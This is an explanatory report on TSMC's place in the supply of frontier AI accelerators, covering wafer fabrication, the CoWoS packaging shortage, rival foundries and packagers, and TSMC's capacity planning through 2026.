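# TSMC's role in the supply of frontier AI chips

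## How an AI accelerator is made and which steps depend on TSMC

Morris Chang founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987 as a foundry, a company that manufactures chips other companies design. It is now the world's largest foundry. It makes nearly all the processors used to train and run the most capable AI models, and it does most of the packaging that joins those processors to their memory.

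TSMC's factories produce so much of the world's AI computing power that the company's decisions about what to build, and for whom, affect how fast AI can develop. Governments have also come to see TSMC as a means of controlling who gets AI chips. How much TSMC can affect the pace of AI, and how well governments can control access through it, depend on which steps of production it performs and how long anyone else would need to take them over.

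### From design to server

This section uses Nvidia's Blackwell as its example. Blackwell is an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia introduced it in 2024, and AI data centres still relied heavily on it in 2026 as its successor, Rubin, came into production.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers lay out the circuit in design software, a market that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain, puts the top three toolmakers' combined share at 74%. The finished design is a set of files that describe the pattern of every layer of the chip. TSMC uses these files to make masks, which work like stencils for light.

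TSMC then takes a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and coats it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the film, one rectangle at a time. For the finest layers, the machine uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A developer washes away part of the film, plasma etches the material underneath, and other machines deposit new material and polish the surface flat. These steps repeat for each layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers and many hundreds of steps, and a wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory.

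The process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as N5, N3 or N2, determines how a chip is made. The numbers are labels, not measurements in nanometres of any part of the chip. Blackwell uses 4NP, an N5-family node that TSMC adapted for Nvidia. In 2026, leading-edge logic, or processors made on the newest nodes, mainly meant N3 and N2.

Lithography also limits the size of a chip. A machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, which is called the reticle limit, and each Blackwell die (a single chip cut from the wafer) is close to that size. A wafer's area of about 70,700 square millimetres equals that of 82 dies at the limit, but only about 60 whole ones fit because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. Nvidia puts two dies into each GPU, so one wafer is enough for at most about 30 GPUs.

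Defects reduce that number further. In the simplest model of manufacturing yield, the chance that a die has no defects is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If a factory averaged one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90% of one-square-centimetre phone processors would have no defects, compared with about 42% of dies at the reticle limit. With three times as many defects, those shares would fall to 74% and 8%. Designers reduce the effect by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, but a foundry can still be good enough for phone chips well before it is good enough for AI accelerators.

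Probes test each die before the wafer is cut, because a bad die would waste everything later attached to it. Good dies go on to packaging. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), places the two processor dies beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them. The memory chips are stacked and placed close to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacks.

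After packaging, other firms do most of the remaining work. Specialist contractors do much of the final testing, and manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the packages on boards and assemble the servers. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, one liquid-cooled rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, which TSMC also makes.

### The customers

Spending on AI data centres reaches TSMC by two routes (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Cloud companies buy accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, which have TSMC make their advanced chips. They also design custom accelerators for their own use. Google developed its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) with Broadcom, which turns Google's architecture into a layout that a factory can build, and later added MediaTek as a second partner. Amazon designs its chips through Annapurna Labs, which it bought in 2015.

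| Accelerator | Designer | TSMC node for the main processor dies |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Nvidia | 4NP (N5 family) |
| Rubin | Nvidia | N3 family |
| Instinct MI350 series | AMD | N3 family |
| Instinct MI400 series | AMD | N2 family |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Google with Broadcom | N3 family, by analysts' accounts |
| Trainium3 | Amazon (Annapurna Labs) | N3 family |

A cloud company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with its own chips therefore still relies on TSMC to make them, and often competes for capacity on the same node. N3 brought in 24% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025 and N5 36%, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, N3 had risen to 33%, N5 had fallen to 28%, and N2 was already at 8%, according to 张's report on the company's October results call, *台积电法说会*. Smartphone processors account for part of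 that shift.

### TSMC's share of each step

Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of packaging at roughly 90%, using TrendForce's market data for 2025 as of July 2026. This figure covers only the kind of packaging that current accelerators need, and TSMC's share would be lower if simpler methods were included.

The 92% that Akimitsu lists for leading-edge logic fabrication is Taiwan's share, not TSMC's, and comes from research published in 2021. The two shares have since diverged because TSMC has run a factory in Arizona at high volume since late 2024.

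More recent figures cover the whole foundry market, including older nodes. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* puts it at 73% in the first quarter, up from 69% at the end of 2024. TSMC's share at the leading edge must be higher, since several other large foundries, such as UMC and GlobalFoundries, do not compete there.

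Company revenues allow a rough minimum. N3 and N2 together supplied 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when its total revenue was $46.7 billion. TSMC expected advanced packaging to bring in a low-teens percentage of revenue in 2026, so wafers probably account for about 85% of the total, which would put N3 and N2 at around $16 billion. Samsung's entire foundry business earned $3.26 billion in the second quarter, by TrendForce's count. If every dollar of that had come from equivalent nodes, TSMC would still have had more than 80% of sales. The real share is probably above 90%, because Samsung also sells plenty of older chips. (The estimate leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself.)

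### Why customers cannot switch quickly

TSMC's market share gives it power over its customers because they cannot move to another foundry within months. A chip's physical design is specific to one foundry's process. The foundry supplies rules on how closely wires may run, models of how its transistors behave, and a library of circuit blocks that already work on that process. A customer who changes foundry can keep the chip's architecture and much of its software, but must redo the layout and the checks on timing and power, and find or build new versions of blocks such as memory interfaces. The new design then needs new masks and test chips, and raising its yield is slow.

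C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, gave a timeline in January 2026, when an analyst asked whether Intel might win business from Nvidia and Apple. According to TSMC's transcript, he said it takes two to three years to prepare a design for a new technology, and one to two more to ramp up production once the customer has approved the product. On that timeline, a company that chose another foundry in January 2026 would reach full volume between early 2029 and early 2031. TechNews' *晶圓代工競爭「沒有捷徑」！魏哲家談三大關鍵* (2026) quotes Wei as saying in July that foundry competition has no shortcuts and is not as simple as buying a bottle of milk at a convenience store.

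TSMC's own schedule fits the estimate, although Wei has an obvious interest in making it sound slow for customers to leave. The A14 node will not enter volume production until 2028. According to 张, Wei said in October 2026 that more customers were already taking part in A14's development than had taken part in N2's at the same stage. Those customers are committing to A14 about two years before volume production.

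Companies do change foundries, usually between product generations. In 2020 Nvidia had Samsung make most of its GeForce 30 gaming GPUs while TSMC made the A100 for data centres, and in 2022 Nvidia returned to TSMC for the next gaming generation. Placing some products with a second foundry can reduce a customer's risk, but the customer still cannot move an accelerator already in production when TSMC runs short of capacity.

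### Samsung, Intel and SMIC in late 2026

Samsung is TSMC's nearest rival in technology among the foundries that sell mainly to outside customers. It has EUV machines and a 2-nanometre process, SF2, but Counterpoint Research says improving SF2's yield is still its major target. The yield problem is a serious handicap for making dies at the reticle limit. Most of Samsung's AI work is on chips other than the accelerators in the table. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in 2025 for its AI6 chip, intended mainly for cars and robots, and Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, chose Samsung's 4-nanometre process in 2023. TrendForce also lists HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack, among Samsung's new advanced orders.

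Intel began volume production on its 18A node in late 2025, chiefly for its own PC processors. It has strong political backing, including a stake of about 10% that the US government took in August 2025. There is less evidence of outside customers. Intel is not among the ten largest foundries in TrendForce's ranking for the second quarter of 2026, although tenth place required only $432 million in revenue. TSMC made Intel's own AI accelerator, Gaudi 3, on its N5 process. In January, Wei called Intel "formidable" and said TSMC did not underestimate its progress, but also that money alone does not make a company competitive in this business.

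SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines, so it prints fine features by exposing the same layer several times on older equipment, which adds steps and lowers the yield. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026 and is now close to Samsung's. This growth is weak evidence of progress on accelerators, because TrendForce attributes it to early buying by makers of PCs and other consumer goods, to supporting chips for AI servers, and to a memory shortage that raised demand for flash.

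Elon Musk's chip factory project, Terafab, may also become a competitor. According to 张, Wei said in October that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity, and that TSMC would have to operate any such plant. Citing supply-chain sources, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, interpreted the October call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power increasingly explicitly.

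### TSMC's own suppliers

TSMC has a near-monopoly on fabricating leading-edge wafers and packaging accelerators. Both steps need things that TSMC cannot make. The most important is the EUV lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Packaging scores 8,100, which is just the square of TSMC's 90% share. HBM scores 4,174. EUV lithography scores 10,000, so by this measure the most concentrated step in the supply chain is in the Netherlands.

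The index does not account for time, however. If ASML stopped shipping tomorrow, TSMC's installed machines could keep printing wafers as long as TSMC could get parts and servicing, and new factories would be affected first. Equipment was already in tight supply in October, according to TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, who said the company was working with toolmakers well in advance, much as its own customers do with TSMC. TSMC plans to start using ASML's newest generation of machines, High-NA EUV, which can print finer detail, in 2030, later than some competitors. In 张's transcript, Wei denied that this was a disadvantage and said he expected the technology to be mature by then and its cost suitable for volume production.

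A shortage of HBM would affect production much sooner, since a CoWoS package cannot be finished without its memory. Buyers at least have three HBM suppliers, although the largest holds about 57% of the market and each new stack has to pass tests with each accelerator. SK Hynix also depends on TSMC, having agreed in 2024 to have it make the base dies for HBM4, the generation of memory that Rubin uses. Some of the stacks that arrive at TSMC for packaging therefore contain a chip that TSMC made.

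## The shortage of CoWoS packaging

Demand for CoWoS packaging has exceeded TSMC's supply since 2023. In July 2026 Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

By outside estimates, TSMC has roughly quadrupled its CoWoS capacity since 2024. The shortage has lasted because demand has grown about as fast, and the packages have become larger, so TSMC gets fewer of them from each wafer. It has lasted even though packaging is much cheaper to expand than wafer production. TSMC's budget for factories and equipment in 2026 was $60 billion to $64 billion, with 70% to 80% for advanced wafer processes and 10% to 20% for packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

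### How CoWoS works

An accelerator needs far more connections to its memory than ordinary packaging can provide. Each stack of HBM3E, the memory in Blackwell, exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 lines, so eight stacks need more than 8,000. HBM4 doubles the number of lines per stack. The organic boards under most chips cannot hold wires fine enough and close enough together for this, so TSMC uses chipmaking tools to make interposers that can hold them.

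CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is the order of assembly. In the "chip on wafer" stage, TSMC starts with a 300 mm wafer that carries many interposers. It places tested dies and HBM stacks on each interposer and bonds them through thousands of microscopic solder bumps. Resin fills the gaps around the bumps, and a moulding compound seals the chips. TSMC then thins the underside of the wafer, adds larger bumps to it and saws the wafer into separate modules. In the "on substrate" stage, it mounts each module on an organic substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server's circuit board. The package then goes for final testing.

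A bonding mistake is expensive because it can ruin two large processor dies and eight memory stacks that all worked beforehand. The risk rises with the number of parts. If each part bonds successfully 99.8% of the time, and failures are independent, a package with ten parts works about 98% of the time (0.998^10). With 30 parts, the figure falls to about 94%.

TSMC offers three versions of CoWoS, which differ in the interposer:

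- CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon. It allows the finest wiring, but TSMC has to print each interposer in several exposures and line them up exactly. Large, thin pieces of silicon also bend and crack easily.
- CoWoS-R uses copper wiring in layers of polymer. This is cheaper and more flexible, but the wires are coarser.
- CoWoS-L also uses polymer layers for most of its area, and embeds small silicon bridges where neighbouring chips need dense connections.

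Nvidia used CoWoS-S for its Hopper GPUs and moved to CoWoS-L with Blackwell. The silicon interposer in CoWoS-S can only reach about 3.3 times the reticle limit, which is roughly the size Blackwell needs, and later accelerators need more. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges that TSMC can make and test separately, discarding the bad ones, so the interposer can grow without a single huge piece of silicon. Nvidia's Vera CPU uses CoWoS-R because it needs less dense wiring.

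### The shortage from 2023 to 2026

The shortage began when demand for Nvidia's H100 jumped after the release of ChatGPT. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that customers were short of CoWoS capacity rather than chips, and that the problem would ease in about a year and a half. TSMC expanded quickly, but the shortage outlasted his forecast. According to a December 2025 TrendForce report relayed by Tom's Hardware, CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L were both fully booked, and Google had cut its 2026 production target for TPUs by one million because it could not get enough capacity.

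TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The usual figures come from equipment makers and analysts, who count interposer wafers rather than processor wafers.

| Date | Estimated CoWoS wafers a month | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Just over 30,000 | Equipment makers |
| 2025 | 70,000 | Equipment makers |
| End of 2026 | More than 130,000, up from an earlier plan of 110,000 | Equipment makers |
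| 2027 | About 200,000 as a minimum | Equipment makers; Morgan Stanley has the same figure for year-end |
| End of 2027 | 240,000 to 260,000 | Optimistic market view |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Taiwanese press |

东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) gives the equipment makers' figures, relaying a report by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. The equipment makers say they base the figures on what TSMC has told them. Chen (2026), in DIGITIMES's English version, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, calls the 2027 figure "market chatter". The 2028 figure comes from a TechNews article summarised in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which presents it as TSMC's plan without citing a statement by the company. The estimates agree on the direction, but partly because they draw on the same suppliers.

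The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in June 2026, in *台积电订单排名出炉*, that Morgan Stanley expected worldwide CoWoS demand to rise from 689,000 wafers in 2025 to 1.39 million in 2026 and 2.69 million in 2027. If TSMC's capacity grew evenly through each year, the company could process about 1.2 million wafers in 2026 and between 2.0 and 2.3 million in 2027. TSMC alone would then fall about 14% short of demand in 2026 and between 13% and 26% short in 2027. The true gap could be smaller, since other firms can do some of the packaging and customers in a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need.

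TSMC cannot close the gap within a few months, because packaging tools take at least seven to nine months from order to delivery. In July 2026, according to 东方财富网, TSMC still had not divided its orders among the equipment makers, who feared missing their delivery dates. A tool ordered that month would have arrived between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have had to install and test it. Builders were already working on the new plants almost around the clock.

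In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed another TrendForce report, based on supply-chain sources and local media, that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%. TSMC had not confirmed it. Such an increase would do little to shorten the queue, because packaging is a small part of the cost of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. It would not change TSMC's finances much either. If advanced packaging brings in about 13% of revenue, a 20% price rise on all of it would add about 2.6% to total revenue.

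### How many packages a wafer yields

How many accelerators TSMC can package depends as much on the size of the interposer as on the number of wafers it processes each month. One reticle is 858 mm², so a square interposer of 3.3 reticles has an area of 2,831 mm² and sides of 53 mm. If the saw cuts in straight lines all the way across, 17 of these interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. At 5 reticles, each side is 66 mm and only 12 fit.

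The table extends the calculation to the two larger sizes that TSMC is developing. It leaves out the width of the saw cuts and the unusable rim of the wafer, and it assumes that 98% of packages work. In October 2026 Wei called the yield of TSMC's 5-reticle packages very good, according to 张, but gave no number.

| Interposer size | Packages per wafer | Interposer area per wafer, in reticles | Packages a month from 130,000 wafers | Packages a month from 260,000 wafers |
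|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 17 | 56 | 2.17 million | 4.33 million |
| 5 reticles | 12 | 60 | 1.53 million | 3.06 million |
| 9 reticles | 5 | 45 | 0.64 million | 1.27 million |
| 14 reticles | 2 | 28 | 0.25 million | 0.51 million |

If TSMC doubled its capacity from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers while its customers moved from 3.3 to 5 reticles, the number of packages would rise by only 41%, from 2.17 million to 3.06 million. If they all moved to 9 reticles instead, the number would fall by 41%.

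These are upper limits, because real output also depends on the supply of dies and memory, and some CoWoS wafers go to CPUs and networking chips. The 17 Blackwell packages on a CoWoS wafer need 34 processor dies, more than half of the roughly 60 that a processor wafer can hold. Filling 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month with these packages would therefore use at least 74,000 processor wafers, before any losses to defects.

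Fewer packages can still provide as much computing power, because larger packages hold more processor dies and memory. The area column is therefore a better rough measure than the number of packages. Moving from 3.3 to 5 reticles slightly increases the area used, since 12 large packages cover more of the wafer than 17 small ones. Area is still an imperfect measure because it does not reflect the dies' process node, the memory's speed or the share of the package that is memory.

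Beyond 5 reticles, the round wafer becomes a problem because large squares fit badly into a circle. Only two 14-reticle interposers fit in straight rows, and they cover about a third of the wafer. Staggered rows would fit three 14-reticle interposers or six 9-reticle ones, but a saw could then no longer cut straight across. Rectangular interposers would give somewhat different numbers. In *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges*, a review of the industry's main packaging conference, Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) also name the round wafer as a limit on package size and on the usable share of each wafer.

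TSMC's answer is CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A square panel 300 mm on a side has only 27% more area than a wafer, but it would hold nine 9-reticle interposers instead of five, or four 14-reticle interposers instead of two. According to *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026), TSMC was pushing ahead with CoPoS in June 2026 while expanding CoWoS. Wei described CoPoS in October as a way to control future costs. He gave no dates for the 9- and 14-reticle packages, although TSMC had said in April 2025 that it planned to produce a 9.5-reticle version in volume in 2027.

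### How TSMC divides the capacity

TSMC does not say how much CoWoS capacity each customer gets, but Nvidia is clearly the largest user. 快科技 reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts 910,000 "units" for Nvidia's GPUs in 2027, up 40% on 2026. These units are almost certainly wafers, because 910,000 GPUs, at 17 packages per wafer, would need only about 54,000 wafers, or 2% of the total demand the bank expects. If the units are wafers, Nvidia's GPUs would account for about 34% of demand in 2027, down from about 47% in 2026.

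Nvidia would still get many more wafers than before, but its share would fall because other customers, including AMD, are growing faster. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 because of agentic AI, systems that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other software. Much of that work runs on ordinary server CPUs. The bank forecasts that AMD will ship 6.75 million units of its next server CPU, Venice, by 2027, compared with 5.75 million of Nvidia's Vera.

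That forecast may be out of date. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (November 2026) reported that TSMC was giving AI accelerators priority and that server CPU orders were moving to other packaging firms. If AMD packages much of its Venice output elsewhere, AMD's share of TSMC's own CoWoS capacity will rise less than Morgan Stanley expected in the summer.

There is less evidence about Google and Amazon. Google's share is hard to trace because its design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek, handle the production of its TPUs. Its reported cut of one million TPUs for 2026 suggests that even a very large buyer could not get all the packaging it wanted. Amazon's position seems to be improving. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said in September that Annapurna Labs was getting more N3 capacity after Amazon sent more chip designs to production.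 N3 capacity covers only wafers, however, and Amazon would need packaging to match.

### Intel's EMIB-T

The main alternative for large accelerators is Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), which connects neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges embedded in the package substrate under their edges, without an interposer. Intel has mass-produced EMIB packages since 2017. The newer EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges, so that power can reach the chips from below. This makes it better suited to AI accelerators, because HBM needs a steady power supply as well as fast data lines. EMIB also avoids having to fit large square interposers on a round wafer, because manufacturers cut substrates from rectangular panels.

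In early December 2026 Intel said it had begun making the first batches of an EMIB-T package about 120 mm on a side, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). Intel had tested memory from all three HBM suppliers for packages of this class and planned to increase production in 2027. It did not name the customer. TrendForce (2026), citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that Intel plans at least 12 HBM stacks in a package of this size and up to 24 in a 120 × 180 mm version by 2028.

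Intel describes the December package as nine reticles, while the packages TSMC has in production are five reticles. GeekRadar points out that the two companies measure different things. Intel adds up the area of the processor and memory chips, while TSMC measures the interposer beneath them, including the gaps between chips. Even so, a five-reticle interposer cannot carry nine reticles of chips laid side by side. But TSMC is already producing its package in volume, and Wei said in October that he believed no other company could yet do the same.

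The usefulness of Intel's larger package size will depend on yield. A substrate 120 mm wide bends as it heats and cools, which can misalign the tiny contacts. Intel has not disclosed its yield at this size. Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, puts EMIB's yield at 90%, according to Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough*. At 90%, Intel would lose five times as many packages as a manufacturer with a yield of 98%, along with most of the dies and memory in them. Customers may accept those losses if they cannot get CoWoS at all.

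Several companies have shown interest in Intel's EMIB packaging. In November 2026, Microsoft became the first to commit to it publicly, although the announcement did not specify a chip (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). Google's plans are less certain but probably larger. Press reports in July said Google had chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for a future TPU called Humufish, and in August *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) treated the choice as confirmed. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) gives 2028 as the year for that order.

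Three million packages would be a large order for Intel but small compared with TSMC's expected capacity. At 260,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package that many accelerators in about one month at 5 reticles each, or in a little over two months at 9. Intel is also unlikely to relieve the shortage much before 2028. In December 2025, it expected EMIB to start contributing meaningfully in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Intel Eyes EMIB to Ramp up in 2H26* (2025), but a year later the large EMIB-T package had only reached its first batches.

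### Amkor, ASE and SPIL

Specialist packaging firms can help sooner, mostly by taking simpler work. The largest, Taiwan's ASE and its Taiwanese subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor, all offer methods similar to CoWoS. DIGITIMES expects ASE and SPIL to overtake Amkor in this kind of capacity for the first time in 2027, largely because of server CPUs that TSMC has no room to package. These firms can ease the shortage even if they package no large GPUs, because each CPU they take from TSMC leaves more CoWoS capacity for accelerators.

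Outside packaging firms are running out of spare capacity too. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that they were raising prices as the shortage spread. They may depend on some of the same equipment makers as TSMC, in which case their expansion would face similar delays.

TSMC has a financial reason to want its packaging rivals to succeed. Asked about EMIB-T in July, Wei said he welcomed the alternatives and hoped they would take some of the load, because they would help TSMC's wafer business, which makes up most of its revenue. A customer that packages its accelerator at Intel can still buy the processor dies from TSMC, and may buy more of them once packaging no longer limits how many accelerators it can make. Wei sounded less welcoming in October, when he said of TSMC's expansion in general that the company had no intention of leaving business to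 others.

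## The wafer shortage of 2026 and the pace of AI

Accelerators packaged at Intel or ASE still need processor dies, and in 2026 TSMC could not make enough of those either. A wafer shortage takes longer to fix than a packaging shortage because a new wafer factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC's output in 2026 therefore depended heavily on how much it had decided to spend in 2023 and 2024.

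Critics say TSMC spent too little in those years and has slowed AI as a result. The evidence that it spent too little is stronger than the evidence that it slowed AI. Wafers were scarce throughout 2026, but so were memory and other parts, and better algorithms make up for some of the missing chips.

### TSMC's AI revenue

AI accelerators accounted for a high-teens percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or roughly $22 billion. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. Growth of 55% to 58% a year would make that revenue roughly nine to ten times as large in 2029 as in 2024. TSMC expected its total revenue to grow by close to 25% a year, which would triple it over the same period.

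The forecast for total revenue already looks too low. Revenue rose by 36% in 2025, and TSMC expects it to rise by 44% in 2026, which would nearly double it in two years. It would then need to grow by only 16% a year to reach the 2029 figure. In July an analyst asked Wei to update the accelerator forecast. Wei gave no new number, but he described growth as stronger than the company had said before, according to TSMC's transcript.

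TSMC does not publish its AI accelerator revenue every quarter. It does publish a figure for "high-performance computing", a much broader category that also includes PC processors, networking chips and server CPUs. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) defines AI accelerators as GPUs, custom accelerators and HBM controllers for data centres. Wei said TSMC leaves CPUs out of its AI figure because it cannot tell which of them go into AI servers.

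High-performance computing made up 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, about three times the accelerators' share. It reached 68% in the third quarter of 2026 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Practically all of TSMC's recent growth came from this category. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's quarterly revenue rose by $13.0 billion, and its high-performance computing revenue rose by about $13.2 billion.

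### Forecasts and spending in 2026

TSMC raised its growth forecast at every results call in 2026. It also raised its planned capital expenditure on factories and equipment.

| Results call | Forecast growth in 2026 revenue | Planned capital expenditure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| April | Above 30% | Towards the top of $52–56 billion |
| July | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
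| October | About 44% | $60–64 billion |

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) also reports the October figures. The difference between 30% and 44% growth is about $17 billion in revenue. Hardly any of it can have come from the larger budget, since Wei told analysts in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He expected the large increases in 2028 and 2029.

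The budget also overstates how much capacity TSMC is adding. Wei attributed the July increase mainly to rising demand and secondly to more expensive tools. TSMC also says that each unit of N2 capacity needs substantially more investment than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14 will need even more.

TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth to reach $60 billion, the bottom of its spending range. The most it had spent in a quarter that year was $15.7 billion. Late tool deliveries could explain some of the delay, although payments for factories are uneven in any case.

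### Raising output before new factories open

For 2026 and 2027, TSMC has relied mainly on getting more from its existing factories. It is converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers in Tainan, and it uses spare capacity on N7, N5 and N3 to support whichever node is short of capacity. It is also closing two old factories that process smaller wafers, and plans to use the space for leading-edge work. Engineers keep trying to get more wafers from each production line. Wei said TSMC's own use of AI had helped, and that even a 1% or 2% gain in productivity was in effect free.

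These measures seem to have worked quickly. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N3 revenue rose by about 72% between the first and third quarters of 2026. N5 revenue stayed about level, so the conversions had not yet visibly reduced N5 sales. Price changes may explain some of this, since revenue depends on prices as well as the number of wafers sold.

*TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) put N3 capacity at up to 175,000 wafers a month in June. Accelerators share that capacity with phones and CPUs. Filling TSMC's CoWoS lines at the end of 2026 would take at least 74,000 processor wafers a month. If these were all N3, they would use at least 42% of the June capacity. Doubling CoWoS output would raise this to about 84%, so extra packaging capacity will be of limited use unless wafer output also grows.

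TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node once the node reaches its planned size. It made an exception for N3 in April, announcing three new factories, and added a fourth in October. The dates below are from 张's transcript of the October call.

| New N3 factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory on the site | Third quarter of 2027 |
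| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

N2 is growing faster. It entered volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025, and TSMC expects the N2 family's annual capacity to more than double in 2027. The company had nearly 20 factories under construction worldwide in October. Its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박, so the current expansion is a large change in policy.

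### How TSMC decides how much to build

TSMC starts planning capacity with a customer at least two to three years before production. It asks its customers what they will need and compares the total with its own estimate of the market.

The customers' forecasts are too high when added together. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three companies each plan to win half of the same market, their combined orders will be enough for one and a half times that market, and at least one company will fall short of its plan. TSMC has to guess how much to subtract from the total.

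TSMC also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies that buy the accelerators. Before the January budget, Wei spent three to four months asking them what they used AI for and whether it helped their businesses. He also looked at their finances and concluded that they were "very rich". By July TSMC was checking the locations, buildings and server racks of planned data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. In October it said it had sent teams to the United States to check construction and power supply.

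TSMC can judge demand better by visiting data-centre building sites than by asking buyers, but these visits mostly show demand for the next year or two. A factory that TSMC starts in 2026 will sell most of its wafers after 2028, to data centres that nobody has begun to build.

### The argument that TSMC's caution slows AI

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that TSMC has passed part of its risk on to technology companies by building cautiously. According to a summary of an interview with him in 华尔街见闻's *台积电疯狂扩产，风险让科技巨头扛了*, TSMC fears building too much because a factory may run for 30 years, but its caution means technology companies risk having too little computing power and losing revenue.

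The newsvendor model, a standard model in operations research, shows why this matters even if TSMC's demand forecasts are right on average. Let U be the profit TSMC loses on each wafer it could have sold but lacked the capacity to make, and O the cost of each wafer's worth of idle capacity. TSMC earns the most, on average, if it builds enough capacity to meet all demand with probability U/(U + O). If U and O are equal, it should build enough to meet all demand half the time.

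If each missing wafer also costs TSMC's customers three times as much profit as it costs TSMC, the best probability of having enough capacity for the industry as a whole would be (1 + 3)/(1 + 3 + 1), or 80%. TSMC would be acting sensibly, but there would still be too few factories. The threefold loss is illustrative but plausible. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% means that it earns roughly three dollars of gross profit for every dollar it spends on making its products, and TSMC receives only part of that dollar.

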